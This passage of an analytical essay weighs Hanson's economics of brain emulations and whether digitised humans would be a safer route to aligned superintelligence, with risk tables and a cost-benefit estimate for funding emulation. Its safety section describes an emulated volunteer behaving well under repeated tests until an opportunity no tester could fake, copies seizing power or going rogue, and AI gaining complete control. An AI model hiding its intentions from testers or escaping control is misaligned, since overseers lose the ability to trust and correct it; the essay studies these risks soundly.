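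Emulations use computing power whether or not they are working, so their wages have to cover their leisure too. If running an emulation costs $5 an hour, one who runs day and night and works eight hours has to earn $15 for each hour of work. One who works sixteen hours needs $7.50. A copy who exists only while she works needs just $5, so she can undercut both of them. This is why resets and short-lived copies matter so much in Hanson's account. He expects many workers to be "spurs", copies made for a single task who then end or retire to a much slower and cheaper speed.

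### The critics and Hanson's replies

Many people find this future appalling. Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* whether maximally efficient work would be any fun, and worried that music, humour and play might disappear if they were no longer economically useful. This could happen without a ban, because emulations who spent time on them would cost more than those who didn't.

Hanson replies that nearly everyone before the industrial revolution was poor, and that most of them still thought their lives worth living. Unlike medieval farmers, emulations need never be hungry, cold or ill. A beautiful virtual house would cost very little compared with running the person inside it. Emulations would also be copies of people who were exceptionally good at their jobs, and many such people like working long hours.

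The reply about poverty is good but incomplete. An emulation on a minimal income might be more comfortable than most people today, but medieval farmers could keep their memories and raise their children, and no employer could reset them to an earlier state. The reply about enjoyment is weaker, for the same reason as in the case of the contented accountant. If employers copy only people who accept the conditions, we should expect the copies to say that the conditions are acceptable.

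Hanson could also argue that an economy with trillions of lives worth living might contain far more happiness than ours. If Kent is right, the total would be somewhat smaller, because copies of the same few hundred people who spent similar days on similar tasks might add less to it than the same number of people with more varied lives. The reduction would be largest for short-lived copies who did nearly identical work, and small for those who had lived apart for years.

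Hanson argues that slave owners gain most when free workers earn well above subsistence, because the owner keeps the difference. If free emulations earn $5 an hour and cost $5 an hour to run, an owner would gain little by enslaving them. But an owner might still have other reasons to enslave workers, such as stopping them from leaving with the firm's secrets. The argument also doesn't apply early on, when a stolen copy of a good engineer could earn her owner $45 an hour.

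Chomanski's protection agencies would also have trouble in Hanson's economy, because he assumes that emulations will have money to spend on their own safety. An emulation who paid an agency 50 cents an hour would have to charge $5.50 an hour for her work instead of $5, and would lose her job to a copy who went without protection. Someone else would have to pay for her protection, or the law would have to require it for everyone.

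In *Random Rights Are Bad*, Hanson criticises a list of rights for emulations proposed by the writer George Dvorsky. Hanson objects that limiting what people may agree to usually leaves them worse off, so anyone who proposes a right that does this should explain why it is an exception. For example, if every copy had to run for a full lifetime, firms would stop making short-lived copies, including those who would have been glad to live for just an hour.

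But he accepts that people sometimes gain when everyone's options are limited, and this looks like such a case. Each emulation gives up her evenings because another will if she doesn't. If the law gave all of them evenings off, no one could undercut the rest by working late. Fewer copies would exist, and each would have a better life. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much we value the copies who would never exist. The law would have to apply almost everywhere, because employers could move their workers to another country in seconds.

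Biological people would mostly stop working. Hanson expects those who own land or shares to grow rich, because their investments would grow with the economy. If the economy doubled every month, a typical $1,000 investment would be worth about $4 million after a year. People who owned nothing but their ability to work would depend on charity, insurance or the state, and Hanson says they should arrange this support before the change comes. That is sensible advice, but billions of people have no savings to invest.

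Even the owners would have to trust the emulations not to take their property. Hanson answers that emulations would rely on the same laws to protect what they owned, and that workers today don't usually rob pensioners although they easily could. But today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves, and many have parents who already are. An emulation who had spent centuries thinking a thousand times faster than her biological relatives might feel much less attached to them.

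### Emulations and other machines in 2026

All this assumes that emulations are the best machines for most jobs. Hanson defended that assumption in *The Age of Em* by asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, AI would take 200 to 400 years in all to reach human ability, which would leave plenty of time to develop emulations first.

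That estimate looks less plausible now, because trained networks already do work that people would have been paid to do a few years ago. They can't yet do every job, but they are far cheaper to run than an emulation would be, and they will probably have decades to improve before the first emulation is ready.

Cheap AI would limit what an emulation could earn. If a trained network could do an hour of her work for $1, no customer would pay her more than that, even if she were the most productive accountant ever scanned, and her computer would still cost $5 an hour. She could earn a living only from work that AI did badly, or from customers who particularly wanted a human mind or wanted her.

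Hanson's argument about wages may still be right, because AI programs are also workers that anyone can copy. They could push human wages down as he describes, and people without property would face the same problem. But these workers would not be descended from a few hundred gifted people, and employers would have little reason to reset or edit digitised humans they did not want to hire.

A digitised person who was useless to employers would escape one danger but face another, because somebody would have to pay for her computer. If it cost $5 an hour to run her at human speed, running her continuously would cost about $44,000 a year. To cover that from investments earning a steady 5% above inflation, she would have to set aside roughly $880,000 before the scan.

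## Whether digitised humans would be a safer route to superintelligence

Even if digitised people could not earn enough to cover the cost of running them, they might be worth running if they could help make superintelligence safe. AI safety researchers want machines whose goals match what people intend, a property they call alignment, but nobody knows how to guarantee it in an AI built from scratch. Some people hope to achieve it by copying human brains. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) suggested that emulation might produce software that was "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

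Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, argued that emulations could be safer than AI designed from scratch. A powerful mind rearranges the world to suit its goals, and most large rearrangements would kill us. Values differ starkly even among animals, and the range of goals a machine could have is probably much wider, so the designers of an AI have to hit a very small target. An emulation would start close to that target because it would care about roughly what people care about. People also know what other people are like, so they could plan safeguards before the technology existed.

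Emulations might also provide more time. In Salamon's example, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a project with a four-year lead digitised its researchers and ran them a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years to work on safety before a rival caught up. They might also find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Such programs run faster every year as chips improve, but emulations on the same chips would speed up too, so the programs would seem no faster to them.

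For all this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The copy keeps the motives of the person scanned.
2. Those motives are good enough for someone with enormous power.
3. They stay good while she is running fast, cut off from other people and becoming more intelligent.
4. Digitised people arrive early enough to influence AI, and the research that produces them doesn't make AI more dangerous.

### Whether motives survive copying

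Small chemical changes can alter how a person thinks and feels. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects people's style of thinking. The 2026 memo that put an emulation at about 20,000 chips therefore suggests that scanning someone might produce a person who is in effect drunk or insane. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom likewise thought it likely that a cruder technology would arrive before accurate emulation and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

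Engineers would notice if an emulated volunteer seemed drunk, but they could easily miss a change in her conscience. They could test her arithmetic in an afternoon, but testing whether she still kept promises would require tempting her to break one. Salamon points out that operators could repeatedly restart an emulation from the same state and test her. She could face a thousand faked chances to steal a password without remembering the others, which would give operators far more evidence than any employer has about a human employee. But an intelligent volunteer would expect such tests, and might behave well until she saw an opportunity that no tester could have faked. The testers would also be deceiving someone who might have the same rights as they do.

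An emulation would inherit even less from the person if engineers didn't know the brain's learning rules and used machine learning to find rules that work. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, the result might be just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as the inhuman rules changed it. Training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human or good, so each gap filled this way would probably preserve the person's abilities better than her character.

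### Trusting a person with great power

Even a perfect emulation of a decent person would be in a position no human has been in, because it could run faster than a human brain and be copied. Most of what we know about human decency comes from people whom others could stop. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to obey him, and some may refuse, but a digitised general could staff the army with copies of himself. Salamon acknowledged this problem by showing a picture of marching soldiers when she said that emulations would have our values.

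In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested copying elephants instead of humans, since elephants are intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. The exchange was partly joking, but it shows how hard it is to predict from a creature's current behaviour what it would do with more power.

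The memo questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. It argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. This may overstate the AI's advantage, since trained networks are hard to interpret too. But the memo is right that a copy of a person would still need testing.

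### Whom to upload first

If the first emulation inherits someone's character, the choice of person matters a great deal. Feygin and colleagues compare it to choosing what sort of god we would like to have. They would accept volunteers aged 21 to 65, and exclude people with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violent crime. They would then use questionnaires to identify people who cared about the welfare of others and had little interest in power. The finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the team could observe how they behaved in everyday life.

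Some of these criteria work against each other. Feygin and colleagues favour someone passive and averse to conflict, but such a person might be bad at refusing an order from whoever owned her computer. They also want the first upload to know a lot about AI and understand its dangers, because they think her most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. Anyone who badly wanted power would have a strong reason to fake the right answers, although this would be harder to keep up while living with the researchers. The procedure also assumes an accurate copy, since there is little point in choosing a kind woman if emulation changes how kind she is.

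Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them turned out badly. Whether this helps depends on whether the others could stop that one. Suppose each of five researchers independently has a 10% chance of going bad. If a single rogue can cause a catastrophe, uploading all five raises the risk from 10% to 41%. If any three can restrain the other two, the risk falls below 1%. The team would therefore need a way to control its members, such as a rule that nobody can make copies without majority agreement. They might also all go bad together if the engineers used the same faulty model of plasticity for each of them.

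### Four thousand years of research

On 2026 hardware, an emulation would run at most about five times faster than a person, so a four-year lead would give it at most about 20 years of research time, not 4,000. Running the emulation for those four years at $40,000 an hour would cost $1.4 billion, enough to employ about 875 human researchers at $200 an hour over the same period.

Better computers would bring Salamon's figure closer, but they would also make the researchers' lives much stranger. At a thousand times human speed, a five-second remark from a colleague outside would seem to them to last well over an hour. By the end of the project, they would have experienced as much time as separates us from the Bronze Age. Nobody knows what this would do to a person's values or sanity.

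Operators could prevent some of the drift by resetting the researchers to an earlier state, but the researchers would then forget their work and have to rely on notes. If each run lasted five subjective years and a researcher spent the first year reading her earlier selves' notes, she would lose only a fifth of her working time. But in four thousand years there would be 800 runs, and by the last she would be reading the conclusions of 799 earlier selves, who might change her mind about right and wrong as well as about AI.

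Making an emulated person more intelligent would be riskier than leaving her unaltered for a long time. Salamon thought emulated researchers might try it, and warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. If a sedative or a single amino acid can affect how someone thinks, a change large enough to make her superintelligent could affect almost anything about her. The memo suggests that such changes would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure its developers had chosen. The argument from inherited values is therefore more convincing for unaltered people than for the superintelligence it is supposed to make safe.

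### Two transitions instead of one

Unaltered emulations could leave that step to others, or build a superintelligence from scratch themselves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a world with emulations would still face a second transition, to AI built from scratch. Salamon likewise said that emulation is not a stable state. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, unless something stops the research for good.

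Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if AI built from scratch comes first. If emulation comes first, let *e* be the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and *b* the chance that the later AI causes one. The total risk of the emulation route is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − b)

and the route is safer only if this is less than *a*. Some made-up figures show how the comparison works:

| AI first (*a*) | Emulation (*e*) | Later AI (*b*) | Total if emulation comes first | Safer route |
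|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 37% | AI first |
| 30% | 10% | 15% | 23.5% | Emulation first |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | AI first |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 37% | Emulation first |

If emulated researchers do nothing to make the later AI safer, emulation only adds a danger. Emulation is worthwhile if they halve a 30% risk from AI, and with these figures they need to reduce that risk to below about 22%. If AI is only as dangerous as emulation, emulation isn't worth the added risk however much they help. Whether emulation is the safer route therefore depends mainly on how much safer it would make the later transition to AI, and people who are very pessimistic about AI have the most to gain from attempting emulation first.

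The risk from emulation itself might be larger than the table assumes. Bostrom thought emulation was less likely than AI to advance in sudden leaps, which would give society more time to adjust. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* question this. Hanson accepted that an emulation is of little use until it passes a sharp threshold, and such a threshold is a good reason to agree with the notes.

### Brain research that ends up in AI

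A project to digitise people might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying a particular person's mind. Bostrom thought this would probably happen before such a project achieved even a distorted mind. He considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch, because it would be messier than the designed AI and would lack the human motives of an emulation.

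Suppose a push for emulation either succeeds, with a total risk of 23.5% (the second row of the table), or fails and produces neuromorphic AI, with a risk of 40%. The risk without the push is 30%, so the push makes the world safer only if it has more than a 61% chance of success. If failure meant that ordinary AI arrived when it would have anyway, the push might waste money but would not add to the danger.

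*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad". A project could try to keep its results secret until it finished, but according to the essay, probably no one could contain such a large project for that long.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, on a 2019 workshop, reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, were more hopeful. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Carboncopies suggests this could be because builders don't need to understand the brain's algorithms. But repairing a faulty emulation probably requires knowing what its parts do, and some of that knowledge would be useful to AI developers too.

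The history of AI suggests that its developers may not need neuroscience. The memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's leading systems, and classes only two, both from before 1990, as drawing heavily on neuroscience. A large spillover from neuroscience to AI is therefore improbable.

In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, one researcher agrees with the essay about projects that aim at emulation but defends mapping connectomes, because it could help explain innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, whereas the parts of the brain that produce these drives consist of a few thousand peculiar groups of neurons. Laboratories work out about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which the job would take centuries, and a connectome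 would show which to study first. Since AI developers can build a powerful learner without knowing why people are kind, he expects this knowledge to help alignment much more than it speeds up AI. The essayist replies that research this safe probably avoids the hardest parts of the problem.

### Computer security and war

The danger of emulation also depends on when it is developed. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that it would probably be safer if developed sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They thought, less confidently, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A larger first generation would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

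Much of the danger comes from theft. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if the owners of computers can keep control of them. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries. A government that broke into another country's data centres could fill them with copies of its own engineers or soldiers, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. The threat would be small while one emulation needed 20,000 chips, because stealing that many would gain a thief only one worker, but much greater if a single chip could run a whole team.

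Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg thought openness would make emulation safer on secure computers but might make it more dangerous on insecure ones. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source software.

### A halt to AI development

According to the memo, emulation is unlikely to help in the years around the arrival of AGI, because it will probably come too late and cost too much. The 20,000 chips that could emulate one person could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

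The memo allows for one favourable case, in which the world recognises the danger, agrees to pause AI development and uses the pause to digitise trusted people. Salamon had suggested a related route, in which a partly controlled AGI helps create emulations, which then design a better AGI. Spending money on emulation now would make a difference only if the pause in AI development were moderately stable, because a very stable pause would last until emulation was ready anyway and a very fragile one would collapse too soon regardless of the spending.

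He estimates that an extra $100 million would raise the chance of emulations arriving in time by at most 0.9 percentage points, and uses 0.3 as a more realistic figure. He gives a 1% chance that the world agrees to a halt and that emulations would be useful during it. He supposes that, in that case, having emulations before the halt ended would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the 0.3-point figure by the other two gives about one chance in 330,000 that the $100 million would prevent a catastrophe.

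The investment may be better value than it sounds. If the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people alive, the money would save about 24,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. The author still thinks the investment is probably not worth funding when compared with other ways of reducing the same risk, though he thinks a first $10 million might be worth spending. All his inputs are guesses, and the result is proportional to the 1% chance he gives of a useful halt, so an estimate of 10% would make the expected value ten times as high.

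Events in 2026 give some reason to raise that figure slightly. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should coordinate on how fast they advance, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. But slowing progress is different from halting it, and the Associated Press reported later that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Emulation would need an agreement that lasted at least a year after AGI arrived, when the temptation to break it would be greatest.

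Emulation still has supporters, and start-ups such as Eon Systems are working on it. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) argued that, because AGI might come soon, people should consider speeding up emulation so that aligned software already exists to reduce the danger from unaligned AI. But the sooner AGI comes, the less time there is to build an emulation first, which makes the plan less likely to work.

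Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* gives another reason: emulation could help people understand human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. It concedes, though, that nobody agrees on the best path to emulation. This reason is stronger, because some of that understanding could come from maps of the brain's drives long before anyone had a working emulation. But it is an argument for brain research, and would be just as strong if nobody ever digitised a person.

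### Keeping pace with machines later on

Digitised people might also be useful after superintelligence arrives. Barrett and Baum list uploading as one way to enhance people so that they can keep up with AI and stop it from gaining complete control. They think this would work best if AI improved gradually, since even enhanced people could not keep up with a very rapid takeoff. They also warn that the technology may arrive too late, and that enhanced people might build a dangerous AI themselves.

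Speed alone would not let emulations keep up with AI. The memo predicts that AI designed for a task will outclass any emulation, because evolution had to build the brain from living cells and devoted much of it to functions unrelated to abstract thought. A digitised woman might follow a superintelligence's explanations more easily than her biological relatives, but still be unable to check them. That might require a very different mind, and she would then have to worry again about how the changes had affected her values. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation, thought that perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence was to enhance people's biological brains first, for example through genetic engineering.

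The memo deliberately leaves the longer future out of its assessment. It mentions that emulations might take part in a "long reflection", a period for humanity to work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible, or serve as a standard for human values. These are reasons to digitise people eventually, but not to hurry. If superintelligence turned out well, it could help develop the procedure, and someone who wanted to be digitised could wait until the procedure had worked on a few thousand other people.
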